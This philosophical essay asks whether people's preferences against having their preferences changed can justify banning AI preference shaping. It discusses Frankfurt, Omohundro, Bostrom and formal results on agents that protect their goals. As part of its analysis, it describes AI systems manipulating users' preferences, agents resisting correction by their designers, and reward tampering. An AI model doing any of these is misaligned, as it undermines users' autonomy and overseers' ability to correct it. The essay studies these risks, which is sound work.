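# Can people's preferences against having their preferences changed justify a ban on AI preference shaping?

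## What are these preferences, and what are they meant to justify?

AI alignment is the technical project of making an AI system act reliably according to the values of one or more people. "Values" is vague, so many researchers replace it with "preferences". A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another, and on this approach a system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as far as it can. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against this approach, which they call "preferentist", in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, but describe it as the dominant practice in the field. Li (2026) finds in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that most widely used AI systems are still based on it.

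However, preferences change, and an AI can be one of the causes. Preference shaping is action by an AI that makes a person's preferences different from what they would otherwise have been. An AI whose only task is to satisfy preferences could do this well by shaping them, and it is not obvious what would justify forbidding it. People who believe in objective value, which things have whether or not anyone prefers them, can say that the new preferences are worse than the old ones, or that shaping them is wrong. People who reject objective value cannot call the new preferences objectively worse, and those who also think that all moral judgements are false cannot call the shaping wrong. But everyone who rejects objective value can still point out that people prefer not to have their preferences changed, and try to use that preference to justify a ban.

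### Two ways to satisfy a preference

When the world does not match what a person wants, someone can change either the world or the preference. A man who wants a larger flat can move to one, or he can come to like the flat he has. The second kind of change can happen without AI. Li mentions Amartya Sen's point that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, so a person with few options may stop wanting what is out of reach.

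The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, warned that an AI might take this route with other people's preferences. He starts with the algorithms that choose what appears on social media, which designers typically set to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues that an algorithm can do this better by changing the user than by learning what he already likes, because it is easier to find things that a user with predictable tastes will click on, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, cite simulations by two research groups that show recommender systems behaving in this way. The simulations do not establish the much larger claim that this effect explains the political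 upheavals Russell goes on to list, from the resurgence of fascism to the possible end of NATO.

Russell worries that a machine given the goal of satisfying people's preferences can do better by modifying them, "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". This applies even if the machine pursues the preferences directly, rather than a poor proxy such as clicks. A later essay, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), describes a gradual version in which the machine subtly influences a person's surroundings until the person wants what is easy to provide. Russell compares this with the way culture and propaganda mould people to comply with existing power structures.

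Suppose Ines wants the polluted river in her town restored, and she also likes rare jazz recordings. Her preference about the river is outcome-directed, because she wants the river to be clean whether or not she keeps wanting it. She would want this even if she knew that in ten years she would have moved away and forgotten the river. Her preference about jazz is conditional, as most tastes are. She wants to hear the recordings only for as long as she likes them.

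Ines has an AI assistant instructed to satisfy her preferences. She wants a river restored, which is slow and depends on other people, and rare recordings, which are hard to find. If the assistant takes her preferences as they are, it can satisfy them to 40 points out of 100. If it instead spends a year steering her towards things it can supply at will, such as houseplants and music it composes, it can satisfy her new preferences to 90.

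Judged by what Ines wants today, the assistant's second course would be worse for her preference about the river than for her taste for jazz. She need not see losing her taste for jazz as a loss if she would enjoy something else instead. But she now wants to avoid a future in which the river is still filthy and she no longer cares. The literature on AI uses "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to keep its final goals because changing them would make those goals less likely to be achieved. Ines has a similar reason to keep caring about the river.

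### Why an error theorist starts from actual preferences

Moral error theorists most need a ground of this kind. They hold that moral judgements are claims about objective facts, and that there are no such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares the error theorist to an atheist. A believer who says that God loves us means to state a truth, and the atheist answers that nothing in the world could make the statement true. The error theorist gives the same answer to "stealing is wrong". In a 1977 passage that Harrop quotes, J. L. Mackie wrote that people who make moral judgements implicitly claim to point to "something objectively prescriptive", and that all these claims are false.

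Others who deny objective moral facts can still condemn preference shaping. A noncognitivist thinks that "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude and does not aim at truth, so she can condemn shaping without claiming a fact she does not believe in. A non-objectivist thinks that moral facts exist but depend on us, as the price of a diamond does, so she can hold that shaping really is wrong if the relevant attitudes exist. The error theorist has neither option. She thinks that every accusation of wrongdoing is untrue, including "this AI wronged Ines."

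She can still keep a weaker kind of "should". Lutz (2014), in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, points out that many error theorists, himself included, reject only moral norms and keep instrumental ones, which tell a person what to do given her own goals, desires or plans. He imagines Errol, an error theorist whose friend Rachel is watching a report on a serial killer and asks him whether it isn't awful. Lutz uses instrumental norms to compare the ways Errol could carry on. Errol could keep his moral beliefs alongside his theory, but that is irrational. He could give up moral talk, but he would lose a useful check on his conduct and possibly Rachel's friendship. He could treat morality as a story and play along with it, but he would have to deceive himself whenever it mattered. Lutz prefers substitution, in which Errol replaces the belief that murder is wrong with the belief that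 he disapproves of murder, which is true and which he can act on.

An error theorist who designs AI can make a similar substitution. "Beneficial" can no longer mean that a system brings about what is objectively good, so she lets it mean that the system satisfies the preferences people actually have. Nobody has to be an error theorist to adopt this definition. Russell, writing in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, says "preferences" where others say "values" in order to avoid preconceptions about morality, and he wants a machine that gets his pizza right and does not destroy the human race. For the error theorist, though, the definition is one of the few still available. (Some philosophers extend the error theory to all norms, instrumental ones included. They would have to give up this definition too if it is to guide anyone's conduct, and the argument below is not open to them.)

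There is also an engineering case for basing an AI's norms on people's preferences. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, asks which assumption about moral facts would be least dangerous to build into a very capable AI. Suppose there are no moral facts, but designers build a system to look for some, and it settles on the Golden Rule. Alice would like to be the only one who eats cake, and Bob would like to be the only one who eats pie, so both could have what they want. But the system reasons that Alice prefers others not to eat cake, that she must do as she would have others do, and that she therefore does not really want cake. It reasons the same way about Bob and pie, and both go without. A system that assumed there were no moral facts would look for its norms among people's preferences. If it found that Alice and Bob both care about fairness, it would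 use fairness to settle their conflicts. Worley recommends leaving the existence of moral facts open, but a system built that way could also take its norms from people's preferences until it learned more.

Worley adds in passing that the system needs "a meta-norm of adopting those values that all humans express". That norm came from the designers, not from Alice and Bob. Errol's substitution leaves the same gap. It gives him beliefs about his own attitudes, but designing a machine that serves everybody's attitudes takes a further step. An error theorist can take that step because she wants to, or because she and others who want their own preferences served find it sensible to agree on it. She cannot claim that anyone is morally required to take it.

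### From "maximise satisfaction" to a ban

As it stands, the definition does not protect Ines. Suppose S(w, p) is the degree, from 0 to 100, to which a world w satisfies a set of preferences p. On the plainest reading, "maximise the satisfaction of her preferences" means choosing the action with the highest S(w, p), where w is the world after the action and p is the set of preferences Ines then has. S(w, p) is 40 if the assistant leaves her preferences as they are and 90 if it changes them. On this reading, the instruction therefore requires the assistant to shape her preferences, rather than merely permitting it to.

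A designer could try to fix this by telling the assistant to maximise S(w, p₀), where p₀ is the preferences Ines has today. The future with the houseplants might then score only 10, because the river is still dirty, and the assistant would go back to work on the river. But fixing p₀ is a choice, and someone who has given up objective value cannot defend it by saying that today's preferences are objectively better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear what "alignment" with a person means once her preferences change. Russell similarly asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time.

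The repaired formula doesn't contain a ban either. Suppose that Ines would campaign much harder for the river if she stopped spending her evenings on records. An assistant that maximises S(w, p₀) then has reason to take away her taste for jazz. Her liking for the recordings was conditional, so losing it doesn't lower the score, and the benefit to the river raises it. Under either formula, the assistant will change a person whenever doing so raises the score. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call the attempt to align AI with human preferences "futile" unless its designers acknowledge that AI can change those preferences.

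A ban therefore needs some further justification. To suit an error theorist, this must be an internal reason, one that appeals only to preferences people actually have. The idea appeared early in an online discussion. Worley (2018) suggested in *Aligned AI May Depend on Moral Facts* that an AI might need moral facts to work out what people would want on reflection. A commenter with the username cousin_it asked why people could not simply want their preferences "to be extrapolated in a certain way". Working out a preference is not the same as altering it, but if satisfying preferences leaves open whether they may be altered, one can likewise look for the answer in people's preferences about that.

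Spelled out with its premises in view, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI should do whatever best satisfies the preferences that people actually have, and no other standard applies.
2. People actually prefer that an AI not shape their preferences.
3. An AI that shapes someone's preferences frustrates this preference, however well it satisfies the new ones afterwards.
4. The preferences that settle whether the AI may act are those the person holds before the shaping.
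5. The preference against shaping outweighs any gain in satisfaction that shaping could bring.
6. Therefore an AI should not shape people's preferences.

The "should" in the first and last lines is instrumental, in Lutz's sense. It applies to people who already want AI to serve human preferences, but not to a developer who wants something else.

Premise 2 is a psychological claim that could be false of some people or of most. Without premise 4, the assistant could wait until Ines has changed and consult her then, when she may be delighted with her houseplants and no longer mind having been changed. Premise 5 requires Ines's dislike of interference to outweigh fifty points, and nothing guarantees that it matters that much to her. Franklin and colleagues caution in a footnote that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. The argument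 also treats the meaning of "the preference against shaping" as clearer than it is.

### Preferences about preferences

The standard account comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to smoke or to hear a record. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt called a second-order desire a second-order volition if it is a desire for some first-order desire to be effective, meaning that it moves the person to act. *Frankfurt's Theory* retells his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and might want to know what craving the drug is like. She wants to have the desire without wanting it to make her take the drug, so her second-order desire isn't a volition. An addict who hates his addiction does have a second-order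 volition, because he wants his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him to act.

Frankfurt held that second-order volitions are what make someone a person, and he called a creature that lacks them a "wanton". He allowed that a wanton may reason and deliberate about how to get what he wants. But a wanton does not care which of his inclinations is strongest, such as whether a craving outweighs his wish to be healthy. Premise 2 cannot be true of a wanton on this subject, because he has no view about what should move him, so an AI that changes what moves him cannot go against such a view.

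Frankfurt noted that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance towards the desires they concern. The addict may want to be rid of his craving because it is ruining him, or because he finds it tedious. So an error theorist can appeal to such volitions without reintroducing moral facts, at least at this point in the argument.

A ban on shaping does not follow directly from Frankfurt's account, though. His volitions concern which of a person's present desires should move her, not whether her desires should stay as they are, and they often favor change. The unwilling addict would presumably thank an AI that removed his craving overnight. Franklin and colleagues mention people who wish they did not have sexist or racist instincts, and such people might also welcome some shaping. Critics have also questioned why a second-order desire should have any special authority if no third-order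 desire supports it.

### Three preferences that rule out different things

At least three preferences could fill the place in premise 2.

One kind is a preference about which preferences to have. Ashton and Franklin give the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes he didn't, and report that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. They also separate preferences about what one likes now from preferences about what one will like in future, since a person may be a little ashamed of a pleasure without wanting to lose it.

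A stability preference is a preference not to have one's present preferences changed, whatever they are and whatever might replace them. It falls under what Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences, which cover what a person's preferences "are or shall be in the future", and they do not treat it separately. It has its own name here because people seem to have it in mind when they say they do not want an AI to change them.

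A process preference is a preference about how one's preferences may change, such as by argument but not by hidden influence. Franklin and colleagues call it a "preference-change preference" and insist that it is separate from the result. A person can end up with the preferences she hoped for and still object to how she got them. They cite the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act as a rule in this spirit, since it would have prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause harm.

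The example of Ines shows how much the three kinds of preference can differ. Suppose she wishes she cared less about owning rare records, because the hunt for them eats her savings, and wants to keep caring about the river. This is a preference about which preferences to have. Her assistant might do one of three things. It might secretly rearrange what she sees online so that the urge to collect fades. It might argue with her openly that rivers matter less than she thinks, until after some weeks she agrees and her concern for the river weakens. Or, when the urge to collect is about to fade by itself, it might secretly keep from her the new friends and interests that would have displaced it. The table shows how each preference, taken alone, applies to these actions, with the process preference understood as one against hidden influence.

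| What the assistant does | Preference about which preferences to have | Stability preference | Process preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly weakens the urge to collect | Allows it | Rules it out | Rules it out |
| Openly argues her out of caring about the river | Rules it out | Rules it out | Allows it |
| Quietly keeps the urge to collect from fading | Rules it out | Allows it | Rules it out |

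The last row matters most for the argument. The assistant has left Ines's preferences exactly as they were, so it has not violated a stability preference. This is still preference shaping, because her preferences now differ from the baseline, the course they would have taken without the AI, and that course may include change. So even a stability preference, which sounds most like "do not change me", is not quite a preference against shaping. It also offers no defence against lock-in, the fixing of preferences so that later change cannot happen. Ashton and Franklin warn that a recommender could trap people in preferences that they want to leave behind.

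A preference about which preferences to have counts against unwelcome changes but in favor of welcome ones, so it doesn't seem to support a general ban. Russell doubts that it is always a separate preference. He argues that someone who says she wants to want less cake already prefers a future with less cake in it, and really wants the ability to act on that preference. This seems right about cake but fits the mushroom example less well, since a person who would like to enjoy mushrooms may have no current wish to eat any.

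The stability preference would justify the widest ban, one so wide that it rules out even persuasion by good arguments. Russell considers the proposal that machines treat human preferences as sacrosanct and never change them. He rejects it as impossible, because having a useful robot in the house is likely to affect what a person wants. He distinguishes preference change from what he calls preference update, in which someone who was unsure of her own preferences learns more about them through experience. If Ines discovers by listening that she never much cared for trumpet players, a sensible stability preference would allow that, but it is often hard to tell from outside whether a person's preferences have changed or she has learned more about them.

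That leaves the process preference, which Russell himself suggests. He proposes that machines learn what kinds of preference change people find acceptable, such as changes that come from traveling among other cultures, debating in a lively intellectual community, or spending time alone thinking about one's life. He calls these routes "preference-neutral" because the person who sets out on one does not expect it to push her preferences in any particular direction, though he grants that some will strongly disagree with the label. Neutrality alone does not make a route welcome, since few people, as he says, expect to improve their preferences by hitting themselves on the head.

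A process preference is easier for an AI to respect than a stability preference, but it supports a narrower ban, one that covers only certain ways of changing people. Ashton and Franklin favor this narrower scope, arguing that it would be undesirable to stop a recommender from ever influencing its users' preferences, because users often consent to the change, as Ines might with the houseplants. They suggest that if a system could foresee how a recommendation would change someone's preferences, it could ask her first, much as film ratings warn viewers before a film begins.

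## Does a rational agent's reason to protect its goals apply to people?

The stability preference, the process preference and the preference about which preferences to have are all preferences about preferences. Ines might have none of them and still have a reason to keep caring about the river, because if she stops caring, she will stop campaigning and the river will probably stay dirty. Researchers worked out this kind of reason for artificial agents, mainly because they worried about what a machine would do to protect its goals. If people have this kind of reason too, the case against preference shaping has a second internal ground, which does not depend on what people think about their own preferences.

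### The book-loving agent

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One is a tendency to protect their own goals. In a talk on the same argument, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would then work against its original goal.

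An intelligent system, in Omohundro's sense, takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, including changes to its own software. It has a strong reason to improve itself, because a faster algorithm would help with everything it does afterwards. But a mistake that changed its goals would also affect everything it does afterwards, and the result could be terrible by its present standards. It will therefore want to work out exactly what its goals are, state them explicitly and protect them.

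Omohundro expects the agent's goals to take the form of a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. An agent whose preferences do not fit such a function can waste its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off by her own standards.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. First, a utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for the time its stored function has the value zero. Second, storing the function might take so many resources that the agent would gain by deleting parts it never expected to use. He thinks both are unlikely. He finds the third more interesting and credits it to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may gain by coming to value retaliation for its own sake, even when retaliating harms it,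 and letting its opponents see this, because they will then leave it alone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake. It is more likely to act on its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. This reason doesn't extend to subgoals, which any sensible agent revises as it learns. If Ines wants a new treatment plant only because it would clean the river, she should stop wanting it once she learns that it wouldn't.

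Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because he thinks it suggests a felt urge. He remarks that most people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His version is therefore easier to apply to people, since Ines can have the reason he describes without feeling attached to her preferences as such.

Bostrom's exceptions are also closer to ordinary life. Like Omohundro, he mentions storage costs. He adds that if others can see an agent's goals, the agent may need different ones before they will trust it enough to make a deal, and that others may want it to have different goals. An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Suppose Ines wants the owner of the polluting factory punished, and the owner, who is a good judge of people, will pay for the clean-up only once she has sincerely given up that wish.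 Her wish for a clean river then gives her a reason to stop wanting him punished. A footnote in *The Superintelligent Will* describes an agent that adopts an altruistic goal because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same. Bostrom points out that this agent could get an equivalent result by acting as if it had the new goal, but Ines could not if the factory owner would see through her.

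### A second ground, without second-order preferences

Both versions of the argument rely on the same decision rule. Let U₀ be the agent's present utility function and c a proposed change to it. The agent accepts c only if

E[U₀(future with c)] ≥ E[U₀(future without c)]

where E stands for expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. U₀ appears on both sides. The new utility function affects the result, because it determines what the agent will do later, but the agent never uses it to grade the result. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The rule takes one possible view, on which an action promotes a goal if it raises the expected degree to which the goal is achieved.

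Suppose a restored river is worth 100 to Ines and nothing else is at stake. The chance of restoration is 30 percent if she keeps campaigning and 5 percent if she stops caring. The future in which she keeps her preference is worth 30 by U₀, and the one in which she loses it is worth 5, so she should refuse the change.

This calculation uses only a first-order preference about a river and an estimate of how much her campaigning helps, so it doesn't depend on any preference about her preferences. Even Frankfurt's wanton, who does not care which of his inclinations moves him, would have the same reason if he wanted the river clean and could see that his wanting it helped. The argument for a ban could therefore start from the premise that people want things that shaping would make less likely, instead of the premise that they prefer not to have their preferences shaped.

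The two grounds, however, forbid different things. Under the decision rule, it doesn't matter how a change comes about. An assistant that openly argued Ines out of caring about the river would do as much damage, measured by U₀, as one that did so secretly. The rule would allow an assistant to secretly make her care twice as much, but a process preference against hidden influence would not. The rule also gives her a reason to welcome the secret removal of her urge to collect, if that would free her evenings for campaigning.

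### Which agents resist a change of goals?

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. In one of their models, an agent chooses two things at every step: an action in the world, and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any function, so the model deliberately overstates how freely a real agent could change itself. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores, multiplying the score k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the utility function it started with, even if it later has a different one.

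They define three types of agent that evaluate the future differently. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes it will keep choosing actions as it does now even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but foresees that modifying itself would change how it acts.

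Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for making legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To see how each type would respond, suppose that γ is 0.9 and that normal play earns an average of 0.3 per step, for a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Suppose also that after the change the agent would play carelessly and earn only 0.05 per step by its original utility function, and that it can enter the command without missing a move.

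The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score at every step, or 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, so it enters the command. The ignorant agent expects 3 whether or not it enters the command, because it thinks it will play just as well afterwards. It is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent expects that entering the command would earn it 0.3 for the current move and 0.45 for all the careless ones to come, a total of 0.75, so it leaves its utility function alone.

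Everitt and colleagues prove that all agents of these three types respond this way. A hedonistic agent's optimal choice is to adopt the utility function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it changes itself. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only turn itself into versions that choose equally well by its original utility function. It can still rewrite its code to run faster, and its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification. Ines could reason like any of these three agents.

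| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act later on | How Ines would reason about losing her concern for the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its present plan (a variant that foresees the change also modifies itself) | "I will be delighted with my houseplants, so it is a good change." |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present plan | "I will keep campaigning anyway, so it makes no difference." |
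| Realistic | Its present goals | The plan of its changed self | "Nobody will campaign for the river, so I should refuse." |

These proofs are about agents that change themselves, whereas Ines's assistant would be changing her. But a realistic agent objects to the consequences of having different goals, and those are much the same whoever makes the change. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' later attempts to correct it.

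A more serious limitation is that the result assumes the standard it then justifies. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the goals an agent starts with, and a realistic agent pursues exactly those goals, so they call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. Their theorem identifies which agents protect their goals, but it does not establish that rationality requires anyone to be such an agent.

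### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about agents with almost any final goal, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines it in much the same way for people, saying that a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends". Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can drop a goal without breaking this requirement, because it has not failed at anything before it drops the goal, and afterwards it no longer needs to take the means to it.

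Southan defended *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, where one exchange concerned a woman called Ronya. Her goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. A commenter counted this as a failure that Ronya could have foreseen on Monday. Southan saw no failure, because by Tuesday eating cake was no longer her goal. He agreed that keeping a goal can be rational and usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that giving it up is not irrational.

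The most direct reply to this is that the agent is irrational while she still has the goal. Another commenter adapted an example from the paper, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. The commenter accepted that Marian does nothing irrational on the second day, when she no longer cares about the wall. But when she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses, so she is declining to take a necessary means to her goal.

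Southan and colleagues had anticipated this as the "delay objection". They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure she would lack something she needed later, such as paint. They make an exception when she will lack the goal itself, because then she never fails at a goal she has at the time of failing. "Means-rationality does not prohibit setting oneself up to fail" in this way, they write. The commenter answered that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means to a goal one has, whether or not one still has the goal when the failure comes.

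Others on the forum thought the argument applied only to short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions would each produce ten paperclips now, but one would also make a paperclip-maximiser want cakes instead. An agent that looks only at the next step has no reason to prefer either action, while one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make has a clear reason to avoid the action that changes its goal. One commenter drew a related distinction, using Vₜ for the agent's values at time t and sₜ for the state of the world then. An agent that maximises the expected sum of Vₜ₀(sₜ) judges every state by its initial values, so it will protect them. An agent that maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) judges each state by the values it has at that time, so it will want to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy. This second agent is much like the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues.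 Southan denied that he was describing either agent. He said that he was not predicting that anyone would change their goals, and that dropping a goal can be permissible even if it does not satisfy the agent in any way.

A third criticism concerned what it means to have a goal. Seth Herd wrote that if someone tells his boss that he has the goal of finishing a report but has no desire to finish it, this is "more of a lie" than a goal. Herd thinks a real goal works like a desire, by pushing the agent towards decisions that it expects will achieve the goal, and would therefore push against a decision to drop it. Southan's definition requires only that an agent intends to bring about an end. A very alien machine might have goals in this weaker sense, and his argument is most plausible for such machines.

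Ines's case is easier. She wants the river to be clean whether or not she goes on wanting it, so she already judges the future by her present preference. Marian does the same if what she wants is a blue wall. I think it is too hasty to conclude that Marian has no reason to press the button.

 

The argument for a ban also rests on a weaker claim than Omohundro's and Bostrom's. It assumes that people have preferences that shaping would frustrate, but not that giving up those preferences would be irrational. Southan's paper is about agents that deliberately drop their goals, whereas Ines's assistant would take hers away. Even if she could rationally have given up on the river, she now wants it restored, and the assistant would make its restoration less likely. Because of the timing problem, though, the argument can't be extended to people who are content to have their goals replaced by claiming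 that means-rationality obliges them to object.

Southan adds that well-being may give people, but not machines, a reason to keep their goals. He imagines the last human on earth abandoning her goal of keeping her values consistent. She has not been instrumentally irrational, but if consistent values were good for her, her well-being has fallen and she has made a mistake about her own interests that an AI without well-being could not make.

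This reason may not protect Ines, because well-being can also be a reason to change one's goals, as Southan acknowledges for AIs that have well-being. If Ines would be happier with houseplants than with a long and frustrating campaign, her well-being is a reason to let the assistant change her goals. An error theorist who accepts only instrumental norms would also have to treat well-being as one more thing Ines wants, rather than as something that gives her reasons whether or not she wants it.

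### How often does it pay to keep one's desires?

Even if some agents have reason to protect their goals, that reason might depend on the particular goals used in the examples. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all the desires she could have. Every possible world is equally likely to suit her, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help predict how much she likes another. He then asks which choices would be rational given her desires.

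In a single choice between two options, random desires are just as likely to favor one as the other. The odds are uneven when one choice leads to another. Suppose Sia first decides whether to keep or change her desires, then chooses between a and b. She will certainly choose a if she changes her desires, and whichever option she now prefers if she keeps them.

In the first case, Sia cares only about whether she gets a or b. Half the time she prefers a, and changing her desires makes no difference because she will get a either way. The other half of the time she prefers b, and she will get it only if she keeps her desires. So she sometimes has a reason to keep her desires and never has a reason to change them.

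Gallow then lets Sia care about the change itself, so she may value getting a with her old desires differently from getting a with new ones. She now compares getting a after changing with the better of two other outcomes, getting a or getting b with her desires intact. The better of two random values will usually beat a single one, so Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50 percent likely to keep her desires. If all three values come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is two in three.

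He calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would pursue. But he does not claim to have shown that Sia would keep her desires in most of the decisions she might face, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions. In some decisions she should clearly let her desires change. Suppose she wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left one again. If she insisted on keeping her desire, she could never press the left button.

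Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue, as does Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Likewise, a perfectly secure concern for the river would be useful to Ines, but to secure it she might have to avoid new friends, unfamiliar books and helpful machines.

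Human desires are not a random sample, so we cannot use Gallow's probabilities to tell how many people have a reason to keep theirs. But the mechanism he describes does not depend on Sia being a machine. A person who keeps her preferences can use them to make her later choices, instead of leaving those choices to a future self who wants something else.

### The river and the records

Whether that is a loss depends on the kind of preference. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if they still feel like it then. If they have lost interest by that time, staying on the shore doesn't frustrate their earlier desire. But someone who has worked for decades to save Venice may want it to be saved even if they later stop caring.

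Ines's taste for jazz is conditional, like the wish to swim, so she loses nothing as measured by U₀ if her assistant removes it. Her wish for a clean river is outcome-directed, like the wish to save Venice, and removing it makes a dirty river more likely. The rule therefore gives her a reason to protect that wish but not her taste for jazz.

She may want to remain a jazz lover, perhaps because she shares the music with her father. But that is a preference about which preferences to have, so it belongs to the first internal ground. Or she may want the jazz club in her town to survive after she has stopped going. That is an outcome-directed preference, and losing her taste for jazz might harm the club.

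This division matters for the systems that Russell worries about. A political conviction is usually outcome-directed, since a person who wants a law repealed wants it repealed even if she later changes her mind. If a social media algorithm changes her mind, she may end up voting for what she now opposes. If it only shifts her taste from thrillers to cookery programmes, she has no goal-based reason to object. The same is mostly true of Ashton and Franklin's examples of film tastes and mushrooms.

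People also differ from the agents in the proofs in that few have preferences orderly enough to form a single utility function. Someone with circular preferences has no U₀ with which to compare futures. Ines doesn't need one when only the river is at stake, because she only needs to know that her caring makes restoration more likely. But if a change would help one of her goals and harm another, she needs a way to weigh them against each other, and her preferences may not provide one.

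People are also often unsure what their final goals are. If Ines wants the river restored for the sake of its fish, and someone shows her that the fish would do better with the river left alone, she loses nothing by changing her mind. Her final goal was to help the fish, and she can now pursue it better. This is close to what Russell calls preference update.

But people sometimes let their final goals change as well. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't especially care for children now but decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that she may already have a final goal of becoming a person who loves in this way, or of living as a parent, and that pursuing this goal involves the change. If so, she is still following the decision rule, but her goals are so flexible that it is hard to say in advance which changes the rule would forbid.

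### When the AI follows whatever she later prefers

The strength of the goal-based reason depends on how much a person's preference affects the outcome. Someone who wishes the glaciers would survive but never acts on the wish could lose it without harming the glaciers. Ines's campaigning raises the chance of restoration from 5 to 30 percent, so losing her concern would be 25 points worse by U₀.

 

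Suppose first that she has a capable assistant with a fixed instruction to restore the river. If they both work on it, the chance of restoration is 70 percent. If she stops caring, the assistant carries on alone and the chance is 60 percent. Losing her concern now lowers the chance by only 10 points, because the assistant can do most of the restoration without her and will continue even if she no longer wants it.

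Suppose instead that the assistant serves whatever she prefers at the time. While she cares about the river, the chance is again 70 percent. If she stops caring, the assistant stops working on it too, and the chance falls to 5 percent. Losing her concern now lowers the chance by 65 points, more than twice the drop when she had no assistant. Her preference now matters mainly because it directs an assistant that can do far more than she can, so anyone who changes her preference also changes what the assistant does. Even the person who did nothing for the glaciers would have a strong reason to protect her wish if a powerful enough AI acted on it.

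The assistant's reason to protect its own goal does not help Ines. That goal is to satisfy whatever she prefers at the time. If the assistant is a realistic agent, it will keep this goal, but her preferences are part of the world it acts on, and it can satisfy them more easily by changing them. Everitt and colleagues note a similar gap in their chess example. A realistic agent will not rewrite its own utility function, but their theorem does not rule out that it might alter the chess program to get high rewards without winning. If the assistant does change Ines's preferences, the two of them together behave much like a hedonistic agent, which judges each future by the preferences it will have in that future.

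In this case, her wish for the river gives her taste for jazz some indirect protection, because the assistant's time is limited. Her taste for jazz gives her no reason to mind coming to prefer houseplants, since the assistant would then supply houseplants. But if the new hobby took up half of the assistant's time, the river would suffer, so her wish for the river would give her a reason to avoid the hobby.

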